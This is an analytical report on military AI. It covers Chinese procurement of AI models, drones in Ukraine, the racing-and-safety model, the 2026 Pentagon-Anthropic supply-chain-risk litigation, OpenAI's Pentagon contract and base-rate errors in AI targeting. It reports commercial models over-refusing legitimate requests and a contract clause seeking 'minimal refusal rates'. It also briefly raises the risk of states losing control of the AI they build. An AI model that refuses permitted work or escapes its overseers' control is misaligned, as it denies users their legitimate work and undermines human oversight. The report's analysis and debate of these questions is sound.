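Chinese developers first built military tools partly on foreign models. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the PLA and its suppliers had very likely used models from Meta and OpenAI alongside Chinese ones for intelligence work. In late December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled ChatGPT. DeepSeek's technology appeared in military procurement records by the end of the following February, according to NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot*.

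DeepSeek appears in these records much more often than its competitors. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that referred to its models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, the Jamestown Foundation found dozens of documents over six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools, and private companies won most of the contracts. The PLA has since also explored using Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models on isolated networks to write software and run agents, according to a congressional report covered in *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026).

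McFaul and Bresnick describe some of the PLA's requests for AI systems and chips in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another wanted a cyber training range capable of "intelligent attack". A PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which American export controls cover, to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on radar and infrared signatures.

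Chinese suppliers often have only three to six months to deliver. This doesn't necessarily make China faster than the Pentagon, whose slow security approvals are for finished software, because a Chinese company may only have to deliver an experimental prototype.

China also appears to be slow to turn prototypes into systems soldiers can rely on. Researchers from the country's paramilitary police wrote in a July article, described by the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, that the military's models mostly answer questions and generate content. They said the models perform far worse than foreign ones, offensive uses are still exploratory, and the armed forces have too few AI specialists. Civilian experts the military recruits often don't know enough about operations.

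Others in the PLA have technical doubts. Researchers at a PLA academy found DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small drones. A smaller model fits, but it reasons less well and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Chinese state television reported a more advanced use, an air force planning system that selected targets and divided up the strikes in an exercise with more than 100 tactical units. State broadcasters show what the armed forces want people to see, so the report is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a war.

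### How far to trust the notices

The notices leave out classified purchases, which probably include the most important ones. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* cites a 2020 CSET estimate that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The priced contracts in the later study come to about $268 million a year, roughly a sixth of that. The two studies used different methods, but the gap suggests most of the spending doesn't appear in public awards.

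A request also doesn't prove that anyone delivered the product or that it worked. Probasco and colleagues withhold references to individual documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check them. Reuters could not verify all the tenders in the Jamestown study.

The people who interpret the evidence have their own aims. McFaul and Bresnick use it to argue for tighter limits on chip sales. The Chinese police researchers wanted more training and stronger offensive AI, so they had reason to stress how far behind China was. American officials who warn about China have the same incentive.

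The notices are still good evidence that the PLA wants AI for a very wide range of jobs and is willing to try many suppliers. They provide little evidence of how much of this AI soldiers use, and almost none about whether China is ahead.

### Russia and Ukraine

A person still flies most of the small attack drones in Ukraine, watching through a camera. Both sides jam the radio signals, and a drone often loses its link just before it reaches the target. Engineers therefore added software for the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone tracks it and steers into it even if the signal disappears. Because the pilot chose the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense.

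Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Nobody has run a controlled test, and the rate must vary with weather, target and jamming. Even half that improvement would save many drones and many hours of pilots' time.

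Some drones also pick their own targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said a Russian model, the V2U, could search for and select targets using an Nvidia computing module. The agency examined wreckage, so its account of the parts is more reliable than its account of what the software could do in flight.

Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. In 2024 Russia began using large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot. Jammers can't block the signal in the fibre, and the drone needs no AI. Ukraine soon copied the idea. The cable limits how far these drones can fly and can snag or break, so both sides have kept working on autonomous guidance.

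Ukraine has organised its buying around this kind of change. Units earn points for strikes they confirm on video, and can spend the points on drones from an online market. A manufacturer whose product stops working loses orders quickly. Ukraine also has a widely used digital battlefield map called Delta, which Probasco and colleagues classify, like Maven, as a decision-support system.

Both countries rely on foreign suppliers, and both depend heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics. In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion said it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits, which the Pentagon was paying for.

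The war in Ukraine gives little support to the idea that the first side to adopt an innovation wins, because the other side usually copies or counters it before it can decide the war.

### Britain, France, Germany and NATO

European governments want AI for their armed forces partly because of Russia and partly because they no longer fully trust the United States to defend them, though much of what they buy is still American.

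Britain has gone furthest with Palantir. At the end of 2025 the Ministry of Defence gave the company a three-year contract worth about £240 million without a competition. The ministry had already promised £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", which is meant to connect British sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. NATO's 2025 purchase of a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System took only six months.

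France tries harder to buy from domestic companies. It set up a defence AI agency in 2024 and has since signed an agreement that lets its armed forces use models from the French developer Mistral on French-controlled infrastructure. But the agency chose the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise, together with France's Orange, to build its classified supercomputer.

Germany has put more of its money into drones. The Munich company Helsing, founded in 2021, makes attack drones that use AI to navigate and find their targets despite jamming, and Germany paid for several thousand Helsing drones for Ukraine. In early 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved first orders for the country's own forces, worth a little over €500 million in total, from Helsing and a newer firm, Stark. For office and administrative systems, the military's IT company chose a version of Google's cloud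 that runs in German data centres without an internet connection.

That arrangement stops Google from switching the service off, but Germany would still need updates and new chips. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to pressure its government. European officials can easily imagine the same happening to a targeting platform. European countries could replace American software with their own over several years, but advanced chips would be much harder to replace.

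### What would make it a race

People often call any military competition a race. Under a stricter definition, states are racing when they want the same capability, each hurries because it thinks the other will otherwise get it first, and the winner gains something the loser can't soon copy.

The United States and China want many of the same military tools, and each reacts to the other. The Chinese police researchers, for example, studied American uses of AI and concluded that China should build an offensive capability too.

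There is much less evidence that winning a race would bring a lasting advantage. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that researchers linked to China's military have used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to help train their own systems. To the extent that this works, American progress also helps China catch up. Russia and Ukraine react to each other faster than any other countries do, but the advantages either side gains rarely last. European governments are mostly trying to close gaps and reduce their dependence.

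The most serious claim is that the United States and China are racing to build AI that outperforms people at almost everything, and that the first to do so could dominate the other. The two governments seem to want different things, however. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that policy debate in Washington sometimes treats AI as a race to such a system, while Beijing concentrates on industrial uses that serve its economic goals. Chinese leaders also want military AI, but they can improve their factories and drones without beating the United States to such a system.

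### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors would give up to win if AI development were a race with a finish line.

Each team in their model has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

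A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on "enmity", a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the best two matters. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without tempting the runner-up to take a bigger risk and overtake it. That level is:

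- leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1
- chance of disaster = 1 − leader's safety.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

The example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4 shows why the formula works. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. To catch up, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, so winning would be worth 0.3 to it. If it lets the leader win, there is a 50 per cent chance of a successful AI, which it values at 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Letting the leader win is therefore also worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the runner-up gains nothing by racing harder. If the leader were any more cautious, the runner-up would try to overtake.

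A bigger lead and less enmity therefore both make the outcome safer. More teams usually make it worse, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that risk can rise when teams know more about capabilities. In the same example, the risk falls from 67 to 50 per cent if the two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know a rival is close behind has less reason to cut corners on safety.

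Later work reaches a different result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once and never negotiate, so they have no agreement that secrecy could undermine.

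### Why the model fits armed forces badly

An army buys thousands of systems over many years rather than winning a single prize and stopping, and it can correct a bad decision, as both sides in Ukraine do constantly. It also can't see its rival's capability clearly, so the simple formula, which assumes that everyone can, doesn't match real conditions.

With most weapons, the harm from a safety failure is also limited. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle is a disaster for the people inside, and perhaps for the army that launched it, but not for the whole world. And precautions don't always make an army lose its lead, since soldiers tend to avoid untested weapons.

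Enmity could be higher than the model allows, because a government in a war for survival might prefer a disaster to an enemy victory. Armstrong and colleagues deliberately left out this case. Also, no single team decides everything, since companies rather than armies train the frontier models.

The model is therefore a poor guide to drones or targeting software. It is more useful for a possible race to build AI that surpasses people, where being first might matter enormously and a failure could harm everyone. Even there, it can only show what would follow if governments believed that being first mattered that much, not whether they would be right.

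### Do the people who warn of a race help to create it?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that American leaders are talking themselves into a dangerous competition. President Trump says "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI with human-level general abilities. The commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes the United States and China as "locked in a contest" that will shape the balance of power for decades.

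Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem determined to race for superintelligence, but that American behaviour could change that. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The researchers fear that the United States might lose such a race, that the race might lead to war, or that both countries might lose control of what they build.

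Some of the people who warn of a race benefit from the warning. Suppliers such as Palantir can win business from it, and AI developers can use the threat from China to argue against regulation. But many analysts who take the threat seriously have no commercial interest in it.

People who think it is a race reply that American speeches did not cause the PLA's purchases. Xi has told his forces to speed up intelligentisation, and their most ambitious goal is to match or surpass the American military by mid-century. The November 2026 congressional report says that people linked to a Chinese military cyber unit repeatedly visited the AI developer Zhipu, most recently in August, though it doesn't establish what they discussed. Governments can also change their plans in secret, so if Washington waited for proof that Beijing had decided to race, it might find out too late.

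This reply is convincing about military modernisation, but it is a much weaker defence of cutting safety to reach superintelligence first. Evidence that the PLA wants better translation software or submarine detectors isn't evidence of a Chinese project to build superintelligence. The critics can't show that China would stay out of a race if Americans stopped talking about one. But some Chinese researchers have used American military AI to argue that China should have its own, which is an example of the reaction the critics fear.

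Even a clear winner of an AI race might gain little. Andrew Lohn of CSET argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026) that a lead in AI doesn't guarantee a country any military or economic benefit unless it knows how it will turn the lead into one.

A government can also prepare for Chinese military AI in ways that would be useful whether or not China is racing. For example, Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States learn to hide its ships and deceive Chinese sensors, and that it talk to Beijing about the responsible use of decision-support systems.

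## Who decides how a military may use a commercial AI model

Companies that train commercial AI models attach conditions to their use. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over two of Anthropic's conditions. American forces were already using Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks, so the case tested whether a supplier can limit how a military uses software it depends on. One federal court has ruled for Anthropic and another for the Pentagon.

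### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides disputed little of it. While Anthropic's restrictions were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

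The Pentagon already had looser terms than ordinary customers. By January 2026 its version of the usage policy allowed it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss adding Claude to GenAI.mil. Pentagon officials told the company to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on those two uses. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy made the "any lawful use" clause general policy.

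Two incidents made the negotiations harder. In the first, in early December, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could stop them. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration who said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this account "patently false" and said every draft contract had allowed missile defence.

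In January, American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and an Anthropic employee asked Palantir what part Claude had played in the operation. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and reported it to the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern.

### From the deadline to the removal order

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers and would not give any of them a veto. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on Friday, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The Act is a Cold War law that lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other business.

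The Pentagon sent a final offer on Wednesday night. Anthropic replied that the new wording would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will", according to CBS News' *Pentagon officials sent Anthropic best and final offer for military use*. Trump administration officials said mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and the military wanted a licence only for lawful activities. On Thursday Amodei rejected the offer and promised to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

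At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if it was unrelated to defence. US forces were still using Claude when the United States attacked Iran the next day.

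Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department. Amodei and Michael had resumed negotiations by then, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic reopens talks with US Pentagon after feud over AI safety*, but they did not reach a deal.

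### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" twice, under separate laws that both use the term. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains why this led to two cases. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code protects the Pentagon's own systems, and a company can challenge a designation under it in an ordinary district court. Section 4713 of title 41 applies to purchasing across the federal government, and challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

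| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| Ruling | Illegal (California district court, 27 August 2026) | Legal (D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1) |

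### The California ruling

The government's whole written case for the section 3252 designation was a four-page memo by Michael. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change how it behaved, during a military operation.

Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could access Claude remotely after delivering it. Anthropic hands over a finished model, and the Pentagon and the companies that run its cloud systems test it before approving it. After that, Anthropic cannot alter the model, switch it off or see what soldiers ask it. To change anything, the company would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon would also test. The government's lawyers eventually dropped the claim about remote access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. They argued instead that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic not to hide something in a future version.

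Lin ruled that distrust was not enough. Congress wrote section 3252 to deal with covert sabotage by hostile actors, and a supplier that openly refuses a contract term is not acting covertly. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. His letters did not discuss any, although the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude.

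She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The company had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without those statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

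The government replied that it would have done the same because Anthropic refused the contract term, even if Amodei had kept quiet. Lin rejected this because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years, and nobody there had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. She also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to answer the accusations first, since the company could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access.

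Lin thought it inconsistent of Hegseth to threaten to compel Anthropic's help a few days before declaring the company a danger. The two actions may be consistent, since an army can depend on a product and still distrust its maker. Michael's email of 4 March is much harder to reconcile with the declaration, because officials who seriously feared sabotage by Anthropic would hardly have been finishing a new contract with it. In April the government was also discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defence.

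The ruling permanently blocks the section 3252 designation. It leaves the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk reported.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The other designation stayed in force throughout. In April three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend it while they considered the case. According to MeriTalk, they described Anthropic's stake as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They weighed this against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

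Two of the three judges upheld the designation in September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Anthropic had argued that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that section 4713 is about people with bad motives. The majority disagreed because the section's list of acts ends with "otherwise manipulate", and a person can manipulate something without meaning harm. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates the product's design by training Claude not to perform certain tasks.

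The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed under the contract. This reasoning avoids the problem that made Michael's memo fail in California, because a company trains a model before delivering it and so doesn't need remote access to make it refuse work.

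The majority also rejected Anthropic's other complaints, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. The Pentagon had not given the advance notice that section 4713 requires, but the judges called this a harmless error. They found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public campaigning on AI safety.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" and that the Pentagon had offered no support for its finding of a risk. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports that she called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department".

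Because the two laws are worded differently, one court required the supplier to be hostile and the other did not. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But the courts also disagreed about retaliation, which the wording doesn't explain, since they were looking at the same events. Part of that difference may be because Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's social media posts, which attacked the company openly. However, she found the same motive in the formal paperwork.

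The majority's reading of "manipulate" gives the Pentagon a very broad power, because nearly every software company decides what its product will not do. Under this ruling, the Pentagon can treat a supplier as a security risk over ordinary safety training or a limit in a contract if either might deny the government a function it wants. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Kevin Frazier (2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary, while Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The Pentagon still has to find that milder measures would not work, but the majority accepted Hegseth's finding on that point too.

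The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Contractors have to act only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, and they can usually keep using Claude in unrelated parts of their business. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

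Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. By late November, the court had not announced a decision and the two sides had not settled.

### What OpenAI accepted

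OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Its contract allows the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, a principle that Anthropic had refused to accept. The contract's limits on autonomous weapons refer to existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters, and involve security-cleared employees in the work.

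Amodei told Anthropic's staff that this safety layer was "safety theater". He had an interest in saying so, because his company had just lost the business to OpenAI. But many others also criticised the deal, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was working with the Pentagon to add protections against surveillance. The wording Altman published rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought.

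As written, that limit is close to one of the two for which the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic. The Pentagon may therefore have cared more about who would interpret the limit than about what it covered. The word "intentional" could also exempt data on Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else.

Documents that the Pentagon released in September, after The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, give a rare view of the contracts. The contracts provide for the companies and the military to share information with each other and hold joint exercises. The companies are therefore helping to develop military uses of their models, not just selling a finished product.

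*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon includes a clause requesting a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that turns down as few of the military's requests as possible. It also cites a separate document showing that both sides accepted an expanded version on 6 February. OpenAI says that the version with the clause is an early draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also denies agreeing to the clause.

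The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew that confirmation a few hours later. The documents don't establish whether OpenAI ever agreed to the clause, but OpenAI's account confirms that the Pentagon asked for it.

The request has both an innocent and a worrying explanation. Commercial models often refuse legitimate questions that sound dangerous. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had this problem with an ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix it. A bomb disposal team, similarly, would need straight answers about explosives. But a model that almost never refuses would also help with the uses its developer most wanted to prevent.

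### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Trump made parts of the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies on 5 June 2026. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), usually called Memorandum 11, has four "pillars":

- **Adoption:** agencies remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
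- **Adaptation:** they adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own where commercial products are unsuitable.
- **Assurance:** they test systems and make sure that these are reliable and controllable, and that no outsider can interfere with them.
- **Accountability:** commanders and agency heads answer for keeping the use of AI within the law and the Constitution.

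Under the assurance pillar, companies must not be able to disable a system that American forces depend on, or to make material changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The rule is about what a company is able to do, and by Lin's account Anthropic already complied with it, because its usage policy gave it no means of stopping the Pentagon from doing anything. OpenAI's plan to keep control of its safety filters looks harder to reconcile with the rule if those filters can block a soldier's request. A company could still train a model to refuse certain tasks if it told the government and the government agreed.

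The order to end contracts applies to companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. Agencies can end a contract for default, when the supplier has broken its terms, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Waivers can last up to a year, but the agency head must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

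The memorandum doesn't define "pattern of conduct", so a supplier can't easily tell whether hard bargaining over a usage policy would count. It also encourages agencies to buy from several companies, which may limit suppliers' influence more than the threat of termination does. By May the Pentagon could turn to eight other companies for its classified networks.

### Should the buyer or the seller set the limits?

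Hegseth's basic argument is the democratic one that voters can remove a president but not "unelected tech executives". Amodei accepts much of this and wrote in February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

The missile question adds a practical reason. Anthropic could write an exception for missile defence into a contract, but nobody can list every emergency in advance. If officers had to ask a company's permission during an attack, people could die while they waited. A commander using models from eight suppliers might also have to remember eight sets of rules.

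These are good reasons not to give a supplier control over operations. But Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it had no way to intervene. An officer who needed Claude in an emergency could have used it and left lawyers to deal with any contract dispute afterwards. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy. Michael's evidence that it had sought such a role was his own account of the December conversation, which Anthropic disputes.

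Anthropic's best argument for limiting surveillance is that the law was written for a world without AI. Agencies that buy records of millions of people's movements have never had enough analysts to study them all, and this shortage protected people even where the law did not. An agency with a model that can read every record could remove that protection without breaking any law. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude might also collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

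Officials replied that mass surveillance is already illegal. If so, a contract that also forbids it would barely restrict the military further, unless the two sides mean different things by "mass surveillance". The disagreement over data that agencies buy suggests they do.

Anthropic based its objection to autonomous weapons on its technical knowledge of Claude. A manufacturer's warning about its own product deserves a lot of weight, but the military also tests models and may learn things about how they perform in the field that the developer never sees.

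A seller's right to choose its terms is a convincing argument when the buyer can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon could. The argument would be much less convincing if only one company had a model that could stop a cyber attack, because its refusal to sell would then be almost a veto.

The democratic argument justifies giving public officials the final decision, but not giving it to the Pentagon alone. Congress is elected too, and the Pentagon can rewrite many of its own rules without asking Congress. The argument also doesn't justify punishing a company that refuses, when the Pentagon can cancel the contract and buy something else.

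### What each kind of control can enforce

Governments and suppliers have four main ways to limit how a military uses a commercial model.

| Control | Can it stop a use in advance? | Who acts if someone breaks the limit? | Does it apply to other companies' models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | No | The supplier, if it finds out | No |
| Model training | Sometimes | Nobody has to, if the model refuses | No |
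| Supplier's staff on site | Only if they see it and officers listen | The supplier | No |
| Statute | Mostly by deterring officials | Courts, inspectors general and Congress | Yes |

A contract is the easiest limit to write but among the hardest to enforce. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the tool could not block anything. If the company had discovered a breach, it could have complained, stopped supplying new models or sued. When the government breaks a contract, American courts usually award money and rarely order it to comply. A contract still creates a written record, which can matter to an official worried about a later investigation.

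Training a model to refuse certain requests works even when nobody from the company is watching, but the model often can't distinguish legitimate requests from illegitimate ones. An analyst who asks it to match phone locations with names might be looking for a kidnapped soldier or monitoring a protest, and the data could look the same. An official can also split a forbidden task into pieces that look harmless. The Pentagon can reject a model that refuses too much, and since the D.C. Circuit's ruling it has been able to treat such training as grounds for excluding the supplier altogether.

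Staff with security clearances can understand context that a model misses. They can ask why a unit wants something, notice when a pilot project turns into a targeting tool, and warn their employer. But they see only what the military shows them, and secrecy laws prevent them from telling the public. Their employer also wants to keep the contract. The Pentagon's reaction to one Anthropic employee's question about the Maduro raid suggests that staff would need explicit protection before they could ask such questions freely.

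A statute has more force because the government can't avoid it by switching to a more willing supplier. Lin could strike down the section 3252 designation because Congress had defined a supply chain risk and told the secretary what to do before declaring one. But courts are not always so strict, and the D.C. Circuit excused the Pentagon's failure to give notice. Secrecy also makes it hard to challenge the government in court. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was monitoring them. A law on military AI would therefore need inspectors who have access to classified systems and must report to Congress.

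The difference between a statute and the other controls is greatest for open models, such as those Nvidia supplies to the Pentagon. The military can run an open model on its own computers, without the developer's staff present, and retrain it not to refuse requests. The developer can attach a licence, but is even less likely to learn of a breach than Anthropic was. As open models improve, limits that depend on the supplier will cover less of what the military does with AI.

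## Whether AI in targeting is reliable and stays under human control

When Anthropic said that today's AI models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, American forces were already using Claude to help choose targets. A person still made the final decision on each strike. The protection this provides depends on how often the system is wrong and whether the person has enough time and information to notice its errors.

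### From data to a strike

A decision-support system for targeting starts with satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and older intelligence records. Software trained on labelled pictures marks objects such as tanks. Other software links records that seem to concern the same person, building or unit. The system then scores each candidate against a description of what the planners want to attack and lists those above a threshold. It may also rank them and suggest a weapon for each. Analysts check the list, and a commander approves or rejects each strike.

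Mistakes can enter at any of these steps. Image recognition that works in one place may fail in another. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time, while soldiers did so 84 per cent of the time, and that Maven's score fell below 30 per cent in snow. The current software is probably better. Links between records can also be wrong, because people share names and pass on their phones. If planners lower the threshold for listing a target, the system will find more real targets but also list more people and buildings that aren't targets. Reviewers may see only the system's summary, which makes it hard to spot an error in the data behind it.

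A correct detection can also lead to a mistaken strike. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, but people misjudged it as a threat.

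### Why a low error rate can produce a bad list

Suppose an army screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters. Its system catches 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else:

- fighters on the list: 90% × 100 = 90
- civilians on the list: 1% × 9,900 = 99.

The system correctly clears 99 per cent of the civilians it screens, but more than half the people on its list are civilians because it screens 99 times as many civilians as fighters. Civilians would make up much less of the list if fighters were more common in the group screened, and much more of it if fighters were rarer.

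| Fighters among 10,000 people | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Civilian share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 92% |

Good human review would make the list much more accurate. If reviewers with separate evidence rejected 90 per cent of the civilians and kept 90 per cent of the fighters, the list in the middle row would shrink to 81 fighters and about 10 civilians. If they approved almost everyone, the list would barely change.

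### Lavender and the Gospel

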